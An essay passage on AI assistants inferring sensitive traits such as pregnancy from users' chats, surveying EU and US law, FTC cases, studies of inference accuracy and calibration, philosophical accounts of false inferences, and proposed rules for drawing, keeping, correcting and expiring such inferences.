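- why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and acceptable for it;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

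People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable, even if it was accurate. A company that correctly inferred a pregnancy from questions about a vitamin would still have to explain why those questions are an acceptable basis for selling prams.

One objection is that the law already does much of this. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts. Since then, the CJEU has brought inferred sensitive data under Article 9. It has also treated a credit score as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and held in 2025 that people can demand an explanation of how such a system reached its result. These rulings on scores and explanations concern decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, and showing someone an ad for prams seldom has such effects. Part of the gap therefore remains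 for advertising, and the proposed right might not fill it either, since a company could deny that choosing an ad is an important decision.

Businesses object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets. Under the 2025 judgment, a regulator or court handles a similar conflict by seeing the contested information and weighing the interests, which would work here too. The vagueness of "reasonable" is harder to resolve. Wachter and Mittelstadt provide good questions, but two conscientious reviewers could answer them differently, just as two analysts can disagree about the purposes of a context. The number of inferences is also a problem, since Monteiro and colleagues' tool drew hundreds about each participant and no company will write a justification for every one. A company could instead write one for each category, such as pregnancy or debt, and the specification could require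 this even though the right remains a proposal.

### State laws on inferences

In the United States, protection depends heavily on which state a person lives in. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile about a consumer. In 2022 a member of the state assembly asked whether people may see the inferences that a business generates internally. Bonta and Lee (2022) answered yes for the Attorney General's office in *Opinion No. 20-303*. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains that this applies only if the business derives the inference from personal information and uses it for a profile.

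A business that refuses to disclose its inferences because they are trade secrets must prove that they are, according to IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022). The attorney general's opinion is advisory and does not bind courts.

Californians can also have inaccurate information corrected. Their right to deletion is narrower because it covers information that a business collected from them, which may not include the business's own inferences. They can limit the use of sensitive information about their health, but only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about them. In Europe the company's aim is irrelevant, so an ad system that has no category for pregnancy is easier to defend in California.

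California's rules on advertising mainly cover data that passes between businesses. People can opt out of the sale of their information, and of its disclosure for ads based on their activity across different companies' services. An assistant that chooses an ad based on a user's conversations with it neither sells the information nor discloses it for that kind of advertising.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines health data to cover information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, to associate a consumer with a health condition. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the consumer asked for, and a separate signed authorization to sell it. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent.

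### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, mostly through settlements with individual companies. Its case against Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app, is the closest to the pregnancy example. Flo had promised to keep health data private, but its app notified Facebook, Google and others of users' actions through labelled events, including one called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". Recipients of that event learned that the user was pregnant without seeing anything she had written. The 2021 order requires Flo to get users' consent before sharing their health information. A label such as "campaign=newborn" in a web address could create a similar problem.

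Later orders were stricter. In 2023 the FTC barred GoodRx, a discount service for medicines, from sharing health data for advertising at all. GoodRx had uploaded lists of people who bought particular drugs to target them on Facebook. The therapy company BetterHelp accepted a similar ban and paid $7.8 million. It had hashed its customers' email addresses before uploading them, but Facebook could still match them with accounts, and being on the list revealed that someone had sought therapy. The same reasoning would apply to a fertility clinic that uploads its patient list to ChatGPT's Ads Manager.

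These cases began with facts that people had given the companies. In its December 2024 complaint against Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, the FTC objected to the sale of inferences about people's medical decisions, politics and religion that Gravy had drawn from their movements. Gravy settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. Each order binds only the company it names, but together the orders indicate what the FTC has been willing to challenge. They give little guidance on a company that uses an inference for ads without disclosing it to anyone.

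### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah closed that gap for mental health chatbots in 2025. Its law applies to chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. The supplier may not sell or share a user's messages or identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, such as when a healthcare provider requests the information and the user consents. The supplier also may not use the messages to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Any ad must be clearly labeled.

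Later chatbot laws don't necessarily follow this model. California's companion chatbot statute, in force since January 2026, requires measures against suicide and self-harm but has no rule about choosing ads.

### Two rules in five parameters

The table restates Article 9 of the GDPR and Utah's rule on sharing as informational norms.

| Parameter | GDPR, Article 9 | Utah, sharing by mental health chatbots |
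|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any identifiable person, whether or not a user | The user |
| Sender | Any organization under the GDPR | The chatbot's supplier |
| Recipient | Anyone; the ban applies even if there is none | Any third party |
| Information type | Data that reveal health or another listed trait | The user's messages and identifiable health information |
| Transmission principle | Explicit consent or another listed exception | Forbidden, with a few exceptions |

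Article 9 doesn't specify how strongly data must point to a trait before they reveal it, so the information type is vague. The recipient's role also matters little under the article. Some exceptions cover healthcare, but a user's explicit consent can authorize sharing data with a pram seller as easily as with a midwife. These two flows are very different under contextual integrity, so a specification needs its own list of acceptable recipients.

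Utah's rule clearly covers users' messages, but less clearly covers what a supplier infers from them. "Pregnant" is probably health information, but "short of money" is not, and a supplier could argue that it inferred this label itself, so the label isn't part of any message. The law also bans choosing ads based on what users write. That practice involves no recipient, so the ban fits in the table only with Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use.

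### The pregnancy inference in three cities

In Berlin, if the user's questions about nausea and folic acid count as revealing a pregnancy, the law requires the company to get her explicit consent before its ad system uses them. This applies whether or not she is pregnant. If she consents, she can still object to the advertising at any time, and the company must still limit how much of her history it uses.

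Suppose she isn't pregnant and tells the assistant that the vitamins were for her sister. The company must then correct the label and notify anyone who received it. But if the company can identify the sister, the explanation is health data about her, and the user can't consent on her behalf. The assistant should therefore delete "pregnant" without storing "sister is pregnant" in its place.

In Los Angeles, the company can use her conversations to choose a pram ad without asking her first. In both versions, if it keeps the label for a profile, she can demand to see it and to have it corrected if she isn't pregnant. If the system matched her questions to the ad without recording a conclusion, the company may have nothing to show her or correct, which would leave her unable to find out why she sees pram ads.

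Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots doesn't protect a user who asks a general assistant about vitamins, since few people would mistake the exchange for therapy. If she told a mental health chatbot that she was anxious about a baby, whether her own or someone else's, the supplier could not use her words to choose a pram ad, even with her consent.

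## Judging whether an inference is accurate enough

None of the laws in the last section sets a minimum accuracy for an inference. A company that labels users "pregnant" must choose its own standard, and the right one depends on how often the label is wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

### How inferences go wrong

In the false version of the example, the assistant attributes one woman's pregnancy to her sister. Users can give an assistant text that isn't about them, and the text may not reveal this. A nursing student might paste in a case study of a pregnant patient. A novelist might write a scene in the first person. A couple might share an account, so that the profile attributes her nausea and his bad knee to one person. Besides the case of the pasted job description, Monteiro and colleagues recorded one in which their tool gave a participant the wrong name because of unrelated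 content. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) read 200 ChatGPT messages and found first-person statements that were part of riddles.

Other errors concern time. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct the system because it had treated a single request as a habit. Accurate labels can also become outdated. "Pregnant" is true for about nine months, and after a miscarriage, a label that was right last week is wrong and painful.

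Developers' instructions to a model can make these errors more or less likely. A prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs the model to list stable traits rather than one-time statements, but it also encourages inference from hints and tells the model to list as many attributes as possible. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) is stricter. It allows the answer "Unknown", forbids guessing from stereotypes, and permits indirect clues only if they are concrete and attributable to the user. These rules would stop some bad guesses, but they would not reliably help with the folic acid question, which is concrete and looks attributable to the user.

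A more basic error is to infer something that the data could never establish. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this conceptual overfitting, where developers force a complex concept to fit whatever data they have, for convenience. For example, a system might rate the state of a user's marriage by how often she mentions her husband. Engelmann and Nissenbaum raise this problem to argue against what they call privacy nihilism, the view that AI can infer everything from everything, so rules about particular kinds of information are pointless.

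### How accurately models infer attributes from text

A common way to test these inferences comes from Staab and colleagues, who in 2023 had language models profile Reddit commenters. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a version of their prompt, which presents the task as a guessing game and instructs the model to give its three best guesses.

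Measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rules. Under the rules in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a model that guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain for someone in Qatar fails if only the first guess counts but succeeds if any of the three does. An age within five years of the truth counts as correct. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred 2,166 attributes from 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. The higher figure matters to someone worried about a snoop who can use several guesses. A company that stores one label per attribute should use the lower figure.

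Even the lower figure may be too high for real users, because the attributes of invented users can be unusually easy to infer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who had trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of role-played users. The classifiers were 91 to 98 per cent accurate, but so was a program that only counted words and short strings of letters in the users' messages, because their wording gave the attributes away.

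Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem by using real histories. In February 2026, they collected the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and kept 1,057 people for the test. They first removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or family role. An open-weight language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then inferred each person's gender, age bracket and country from the remaining messages. The researchers compared its answers with the volunteers' self-reports. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of people given a label for whom it is correct.

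| Group | Users | Share of the group the model identified | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 50% | 76% |
| Men | 697 | 89% | 79% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| Living in India | 456 | 95% | 88% |
| Living in Pakistan | 190 | 53% | 98% |

The model got about 76 per cent of people's genders right overall, only about 10 points more than the 66 per cent it would have scored by labelling everybody a man. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men.

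Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of the model's explanations for its answers and found four stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. Its explanations may not give the real reasons for its answers, but its errors fit these stereotypes. For example, it placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. In one run, it placed 124 people outside the study's four countries, 113 of them in the United States or Britain, where nobody in the study lived.

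More conversation did not always help much. When the model eventually inferred a person's gender or country correctly, it had typically done so after 5 per cent of their history, compared with 70 per cent for age.

A company's own system might do better than this. It could use the statements that the researchers removed, and Zaman and Garimella accept that a stronger commercial model might extract more. But gender and country are among the easier attributes to infer. The model also inferred education and monthly income from the chats of 212 of the Indian volunteers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for education but only 0.56 for income.

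Even claims that look like facts can be wrong. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) rated the accuracy of chatbots' statements about their users. Among statements classed as facts rather than inferences, 93 per cent of those about the languages a user speaks received one of the top two accuracy ratings, compared with only 50 per cent of those about where the user came from.

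Inferring attributes from advertising data is no more reliable. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether a language model could reconstruct people's attributes from the ads that websites had shown them. Google's Gemini identified gender correctly 76 per cent of the time, but age bracket only 41 per cent of the time and party preference 42 per cent. Its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average, which is accurate enough for advertising trainers but not for determining whether someone is an adult.

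None of these studies measured pregnancy, which differs from gender and country in being rare.

### Why a rare attribute produces mostly false labels

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2 per cent are pregnant. Its model correctly flags 80 per cent of the pregnant users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, but a classifier with these error rates would be fairly good.

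| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model classifies 947,000 people correctly, or 94.7 per cent. Yet only 16,000 of the 65,000 people it flags are pregnant, so its positive predictive value is about 25 per cent. Most of the flags are wrong because far more people are not pregnant than are, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the first group produces more flags than correctly flagging 80 per cent of the second. Overall accuracy is close to useless here, since a model that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

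In general, if *b* is the share of users who have the attribute, *s* the share of them the model correctly flags, and *f* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). To raise it to 80 per cent in this example without missing more pregnant users, the company would have to cut *f* from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. It could instead use the model only where pregnancy is common. In an app where 30 per cent of users are pregnant, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of 87 per cent. A company therefore can't assume that a vendor's accuracy figure from one population will hold in another.

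Governments face the same statistical problem. EU law requires authorities to screen air passengers' booking records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still flag 500,000 innocent people a year. Removing bias from the system would not change this, because the problem comes from how few passengers are terrorists.

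### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

A positive predictive value of 25 per cent may be good enough for some uses. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is pregnant, *M* the loss from doing nothing if she is, and *W* the loss from acting if she isn't. Acting is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

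An assistant answering a question about recipes could mention that pregnant women should avoid certain cheeses. If the user is pregnant and the assistant leaves this out, she might fall ill. If she isn't, she reads one irrelevant sentence. With *M* at 20 and *W* at 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so the assistant should mention the cheeses. The threshold is much higher for telling an advertiser that she is pregnant. If the company doesn't disclose a real pregnancy, she misses an ad for prams. If it discloses a false one, she may get baby ads for months and have to explain them to her partner. With *M* at 1 and *W* at 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The same label, at 25 per cent, is therefore accurate enough for the recipe answer but falls far short of the threshold for telling the advertiser.

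The calculation depends on whose interests the company counts. A pram seller would gladly advertise to the 65,000 flagged users, because they are about 12 times as likely to be pregnant as the average user and a wasted ad costs little. The mistakes harm the women who aren't pregnant, but those women have no part in the sale, so market pressure will not push accuracy anywhere near 95 per cent. Contextual integrity gives a reason to count the women's interests, but it provides no numbers for the calculation.

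Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults to estimate the highest false positive rate that people considered justified for the sake of security. It was 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel, although the consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger would be the same. This suggests that the accuracy people demand varies with the context, as contextual integrity would predict.

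The survey's rates are hard to accept as a guide. In the pregnancy example, a false positive rate of 14.7 per cent would produce about 144,000 false labels, and only 10 per cent of the positive labels would be correct. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' trust in their authorities may explain the survey result, but they question how well people account for harms that fall on others. A company running a similar survey should probably ask about numbers of people rather than percentages.

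### Stated confidence and calibration

The threshold rule requires a probability for each user. Language models readily supply a number, but it may not be the probability that the inference is true. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* uses a prompt that assigns a confidence between 0.6 and 0.89 when an attribute is "clearly implied" or there are "repeated hints". A score of 0.7 on this scale describes how strong the evidence seems and does not mean that seven in ten such inferences are true. For example, a woman who asks about folic acid, nausea and cots has given repeated hints of a pregnancy, but if all three questions are for her sister, the repetition is no evidence about whose pregnancy it is.

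*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard definition of calibration. Confidence is calibrated if, among answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, the share that are correct is *c*. The company also needs confidence scores to be higher for users who are pregnant, because a system that assigned every user a 2 per cent chance of being pregnant would be perfectly calibrated in the example but couldn't tell one user from another.

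Current models' inferences are not always accurate enough. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could work out writers' ages from their answers to a question about happiness, and reports wrong attributions and poorly calibrated confidence. The study used only three test items and had no human judges for comparison, so it shows that the problem can be severe but not how common it is.

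Recalibration can correct much of the error in a model's stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models differed from their actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. The researchers used a separate set of answers to measure how often the models were right at each confidence level, then replaced the stated confidence with that rate. This reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 3.2 points. The models were not profiling users in these tests, so the figures may not apply to inferences about users.

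To recalibrate a pregnancy inference, the company would also need to know which users are pregnant. It could ask a sample of them, but the women who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Purchases are a poor substitute for asking, because a user who bought a pram for her sister would be counted as pregnant. A score that is calibrated on average can still be badly wrong for a group. Zaman and Garimella's model assigned the wrong age bracket to every user over 45, so any confidence above zero was too high for those users.

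### Whether a false inference violates privacy

We have so far treated a false label as a harm, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also a breach of privacy. If it is not, contextual integrity, as a theory of privacy, may be the wrong tool for the 49,000 women and men whom the model wrongly flagged.

Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, holds that a false inference about someone doesn't breach their privacy. He defines privacy as a relation between a person, a set of true propositions about that person, and an audience that lacks access to them. He imagines John, who keeps secret his mother's story that his father is a convicted murderer. The story is false, so although John believed he was keeping something private, "there was nothing to be private about". *The Epistemology of Privacy* (2025) defends a similar condition, that people lose privacy over a piece of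 information only if it is true and someone believes it on decent grounds. By this standard, if a company infers that a user is pregnant when she was asking for her sister, she has not lost any privacy about a pregnancy, and any wrong the company has done her is of another kind.

Theories of this sort need not require strict knowledge. Fallis (2013), in *Privacy and Lack of Knowledge*, argues that someone can lose privacy about a fact even if nobody comes to know it. Blaauw borrows Fallis's example of a compulsive liar who happens to pass on a true secret. The listener can't know it's true because the source is unreliable, but the secret is no longer fully safe. Blaauw concludes that privacy comes in degrees and shrinks as the audience's grounds for belief get stronger, though a lucky guess does not reduce it. On this view, if only a quarter of a flagged group are pregnant, a user in that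 group who is pregnant would have lost a little privacy.

Kerr (2019) argues in *Schrödinger's Robot* that AI systems working alone can diminish privacy and in some cases already do. He rejects the usual view that software without a mind can't reduce anyone's privacy until a human looks. On that view, it may seem odd to discuss what an advertising system knows or believes.

The harder problem for the truth requirement is that some intrusions seem wrong whatever the intruder comes to believe. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* (2025) recounts a case from Kappel's *Epistemological Dimensions of Informational Privacy* (2013). Someone breaks into a neighbour's house, reads a letter in German, which the burglar understands poorly, and wrongly concludes that the neighbour belongs to a neo-Nazi party. Kappel accepts that the neighbour's privacy is undiminished, since the belief is false,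 but insists that the burglar has violated the neighbour's right to privacy. This leaves the puzzle of how someone can violate a right to privacy without reducing privacy.

Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, treats the right to privacy as a restriction on inquiry. To inquire is to want the answer to a question and take steps towards it. Someone who reads another person's diary and misunderstands every page has still inquired into that person's life, and so may have violated the right. Similarly, a company may wrong an assistant's users when it runs an analysis to find out who is pregnant, whether or not the results are accurate. Matching conversations to pram ads without trying to find out whether anyone is pregnant is less clearly an inquiry, but Munch would extend the account to steps that could form part of one, even if nobody takes them with that aim.

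Munch argues only that inquiry is necessary for a privacy violation. A midwife, for example, routinely inquires into pregnancies without violating anyone's privacy. We need a further theory to distinguish the midwife from the advertiser, and contextual integrity is well suited to that because it includes roles and purposes.

*Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* goes further and proposes that even a false belief can diminish privacy if it is warranted, meaning that the person holding it has reasonable grounds for it. Defamation doesn't fit such cases because it requires that someone communicate the falsehood and, typically, that this damage a reputation, whereas a false "pregnant" label can sit unread in a profile and is hardly a slur. Calling the intrusion an attempted violation doesn't fit either. If an employer opens an employee's letter and reads that she has Covid, but the test was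 a false positive, it would be strange for the test's reliability to determine whether the employer had invaded her privacy or only tried to. The same would apply to a hacker who stole hundreds of medical records, some of them mistaken. The law treats discrimination in a comparable way, since an employer who mistreats someone for belonging to a religion has discriminated even if the person doesn't belong to it.

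This proposal would protect the user in both versions, because her questions are reasonable grounds for suspecting a pregnancy. But it has the awkward consequence that flimsier evidence makes a privacy complaint weaker, so a company with a careless model would commit fewer privacy violations than one with a careful model. Munch's account avoids this because it doesn't depend on the quality of the result.

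A false label can also lead people to reveal true information. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has pointed out that people may reveal private facts to end a false rumour. Similarly, a user who corrects her assistant by explaining that the vitamins were for her sister reveals a private fact about her sister.

### Three ways to bring accuracy into contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is about flows of information rather than beliefs, so it doesn't have to settle this dispute. But none of its five parameters is whether the information is true, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum's observation that any inference needs "a valid pathway to warranted belief" doesn't make that pathway a parameter. There are at least three ways to add a test of accuracy.

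One option is to make a standard of proof part of the transmission principle, so that an inference may be passed on only if it meets that standard. EU law on air passengers already does this. If software flags a passenger, a person at the responsible unit has to review the result, and the unit may send the police only a "verified result", and only with reasonable suspicion. An equivalent rule for an assistant would let the label "pregnant" reach a third party only after the user has confirmed it. This is definite enough for an engineer to implement, and it needs no change to the theory. However, it doesn't cover labels that the company infers and keeps to itself. Verified results may also still include false positives, as Wernick and colleagues note. And asking a user whether she is pregnant reveals the inference to her and to anyone beside her.

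Another way is to change the information type from "pregnancy" to "the platform's guess that she is pregnant". This describes more accurately what the advertiser gets. It also makes the statement true in both versions, because the platform did make that guess, so even Blaauw could allow that there is something to keep private. But companies may claim that guesses deserve looser rules than facts. People don't ordinarily excuse a colleague for telling the office that someone is "probably pregnant" just because the colleague said "probably". Recipients may also drop the qualification, so that an advertiser's database records the guess as a fact. The new information type is therefore safe only if the guess carries at least the restrictions that apply to the fact.

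The remaining option is to keep the theory unchanged and add a separate duty of accuracy, as European data protection law does. This duty applies even to labels the company keeps but doesn't share. It also covers the novelist, whose case has no correct subject because nobody in it is pregnant. But checking accuracy can require more data. To confirm that a user is pregnant, a company might examine her purchases, location and calendar, and Munch would count each step as further inquiry into her life. The duty should therefore let the company delete a doubtful label instead of investigating it.

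The three approaches are compatible, and a specification needs more than one of them. Recording an inferred label as a guess prevents the company's own staff from mistaking it for something the user stated. A standard of proof can then govern which inferences the company shares, and the duty of accuracy can apply to those it keeps. Contextual integrity does not determine any of the numbers involved, such as how much proof to require before sharing an inference with an advertiser.

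### Why accuracy does not cure exposure

Suppose the company improves its model until it correctly flags 99 per cent of pregnant users and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. False labels fall from 49,000 to 980. The model now flags 20,780 people, of whom 19,800 are pregnant, a positive predictive value of 95 per cent. This value just passes the threshold calculated earlier, so under that rule the company could share the inference with advertisers.

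But suppose a quarter of the 20,000 pregnant users have told nobody. The old model identified 4,000 of these women. The new one identifies 4,950, and each of them is worse off than before. When three-quarters of the labels were false, an advertiser couldn't conclude much about any one person, and a woman on the list could plausibly deny being pregnant. She can't plausibly deny it when 95 per cent of the labels are correct. On Blaauw's account, too, she has less privacy when the advertiser has better grounds for believing she is pregnant. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the model similarly exposed the people who fitted its stereotypes and misdescribed those who didn't.

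The threshold rule was wrong because it left out the harm that acting on a true inference can do. If *E* is the harm to a pregnant user of having her secret revealed, sharing is worthwhile only when *p*(*M* − *E*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. For a woman who has told nobody, *E* is likely to be far larger than *M*, the value of seeing an ad for prams. If so, the left side is negative, and sharing is not worthwhile even when *p* is 100 per cent.

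## Setting rules for drawing and keeping inferences

If a woman has told nobody that she is pregnant, the company protects her best by never recording an inference that she is. A rule against sharing the inference protects her less, because the company would still hold it and could change the rule later. The specification must therefore also define when the system may draw an inference and how long it may keep one.

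### Self-description and task material

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study distinguished what they told ChatGPT about themselves from what they gave it to complete a task. They generally resisted conclusions drawn from task material. One had brainstormed for a class on acting for business, and the tool inferred that they were interested in acting. It also treated class assignments as lasting research interests, and mistook messages from someone sharing a participant's account for the participant's own.

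ChatGPT makes similar mistakes. Dash found that after one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That may well be true, but the user could also have been choosing music for a friend's party.

Contextual integrity supports the participants' distinction. People share task material on the condition that the assistant uses it for the task, and that condition is part of the transmission principle. A profile entry would also carry information from one situation into every later one. The specification can therefore let the assistant keep inferences only from messages in which users describe themselves, such as "I'm in my second trimester", and not from pasted documents, fiction or general questions. Software will sometimes misclassify a message, so it should treat doubtful cases, such as the question about how much folic acid a person should take,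 as task material.

### Enough evidence for a lasting claim

One participant complained that the system turned a single mention into "a large core memory". Monteiro and colleagues recommend a minimum amount of evidence but do not suggest a figure. Contextual integrity does not provide one either, because the minimum is a test of accuracy. A workable minimum might be two self-descriptions from separate conversations. Counting messages would be too lenient, because someone could ask a dozen questions in one evening on her sister's behalf.

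At least one piece of evidence should identify the user as the subject, as "my scan is on Tuesday" does. Without that, separate conversations aren't enough, because they might be about someone else, such as a sister the user has been helping for months.

An assistant should not count its own earlier inferences as evidence. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), memory software commonly retrieves related memories and gives them to a language model along with the new messages, and the model then writes further memories. A mistaken inference that a user is pregnant could therefore lead to the memory "is preparing for a baby", which would then seem to confirm the pregnancy. Dash found that, on average, only 47 per cent of the words in a ChatGPT memory also appeared in the message that had triggered it, but many more appeared elsewhere in the user's history, including past memories. Earlier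 memories may have shaped later ones, although the history would contain more of the same words anyway because it is longer than a single message.

### Whether the inference serves the request

Some inferences are accurate and well supported but of no use to the user. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants accepted an inference about how she planned things but could not see why it would be useful to the system. The specification can require that an inference improve the answer to something the user asked. This rule should refer to the user's request rather than "the service", or the company could argue that relevant ads are part of the service.

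Under this test, the assistant rarely needs to decide whether the user is pregnant. It can give the recommended amounts of folic acid for pregnant women and for everyone else, which answers the question in both versions of the example. To search for larger flats, it needs to know how many rooms the user wants, but not why.

### Why limiting input is not enough

A company could instead encourage users to reveal less. *Beyond PII* tested how well people can do this by asking 240 Americans to each read four short texts, guess what a language model could infer from them, and rewrite them to prevent the inference. Their guesses were only a little better than chance, and their rewrites worked in 28 per cent of cases. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. Ordinary users would probably do worse, since the researchers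 told participants which attribute to hide before they rewrote the texts.

Software can rewrite a single prompt so that it reveals less about the user. Dash trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", and more than 94 per cent of such rewrites prevented the system from attributing the sensitive fact to the user. But a series of harmless messages can together reveal a secret. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote long artificial conversations containing 456 secrets, along with scattered evidence that never stated them. A model recovered none of the secrets from the single most revealing piece of evidence for each, but 96 to 99 per cent from the combined evidence. Because the researchers designed the evidence to work this way, the figures show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

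The user's question about flats reveals nothing by itself, and making it vaguer would give her worse results. The specification must therefore limit what the system infers from her messages as well as what it collects.

### Inferences that protect people

The company has promised to keep ads away from children and from questions about personal health, such as the one about folic acid. A complete ban on inferring health or age would prevent it from keeping either promise, because some system has to detect that a question concerns personal health, or that a user is a child, before it can withhold ads.

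OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may predict that a user is under 18 even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. It can then move the account to a version for teenagers, which has no ads and limits some content and features. An adult can reverse this through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that it stops predicting the user's age after verification. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults object to giving more personal details to disprove a wrong guess. OpenAI also says it uses the resulting age information only as its privacy policy describes, which is a weaker commitment than using it only to protect minors.

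Contextual integrity can allow a protective inference while forbidding the same inference for advertising, provided that use is one of its parameters. The specification could confine protective inferences with these rules:

- The inference may block an ad, but may never help to choose or price one.
- The ad system receives only "no ads", without the reason.
- The system does not add the inference to the user's memory or ad topics.
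- If the system is unsure, it shows no ad.

It is harder to decide how long to keep a chat's topic label. If the system discarded the label "personal health" when the chat ended, the ad system could use that chat a week later to choose an ad beside a question about flats. But if the system kept the label, the company would have an index of its users' medical conversations. The system could instead put the same "exclude from ads" mark on every chat about health, politics or another excluded topic, and keep the mark for as long as it keeps the chat. Someone who saw only the mark would not learn which topic applied.

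Predicted age needs similar treatment, but the company should set separate thresholds for withholding ads and for restricting features. An adult mistaken for a minor loses very little by not seeing ads and should not have to prove anything, but has a better reason to seek a correction if they lose features. The company should not use a date of birth obtained through Persona to target ads.

A company could still repurpose a confined inference. Discarding the reason protects against this better than a promise not to do it. In Europe, classifying a chat as about someone's health may itself fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, because the article's ban on processing sensitive data applies whatever the company's aim. The company would then need an exception that permits its safeguard.

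### Correction, restriction and expiry

To correction for misrepresentation and restriction for exposure, Monteiro and colleagues add expiry for inferences that concern a passing circumstance.

Retracting a false "pregnant" label does not remove the messages behind it, so the system may draw the same conclusion again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five memory designs and four language models. They deleted the message that stated each secret and everything the system had derived from that message. The assistant then answered fewer questions about the secrets, because its search often missed the remaining evidence. When the researchers gave the model that evidence directly, it still recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets. After they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, 39 to 76 per cent were still recoverable.

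A retraction should also stop the system from drawing the inference again. The company could record "the user says she is not pregnant", but that would be a new statement about her health. A better entry would be "draw no conclusions about pregnancy", which is the same whether she rejected the inference because it was false or because it was true but secret. She would not have to explain herself or mention her sister. Even this entry could lead someone to suspect a pregnancy, so the company could apply the block to every user by default. Users who want the assistant to remember a pregnancy could ask it to.

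Restricting how the assistant uses an inference makes sense when the inference is accurate and has some use. The user might let the assistant consider her insomnia when she asks about her health, but not when it plans a dinner party or chooses an ad. The restriction has to list permitted uses, because a list of forbidden uses would omit any that the company invents later.

Expiry suits facts that hold only for a time, and one participant wanted information from a particular task forgotten once the task ended. Monteiro and colleagues call this remedy "decay", but engineers often use that word for something weaker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI memory, found that most systems that forget do so by giving old records less weight, so the right query can still retrieve them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one system that hides old versions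 from normal searches but keeps them all for auditing. The specification should define expiry as deletion by a set date.

### When a conclusion loses its support

Every inference the system keeps should link to the messages behind it. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used such links to tell whether the tool had misread something or made something up, and to decide what to correct or restrict. When OpenAI first announced ChatGPT's memory, it said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations".

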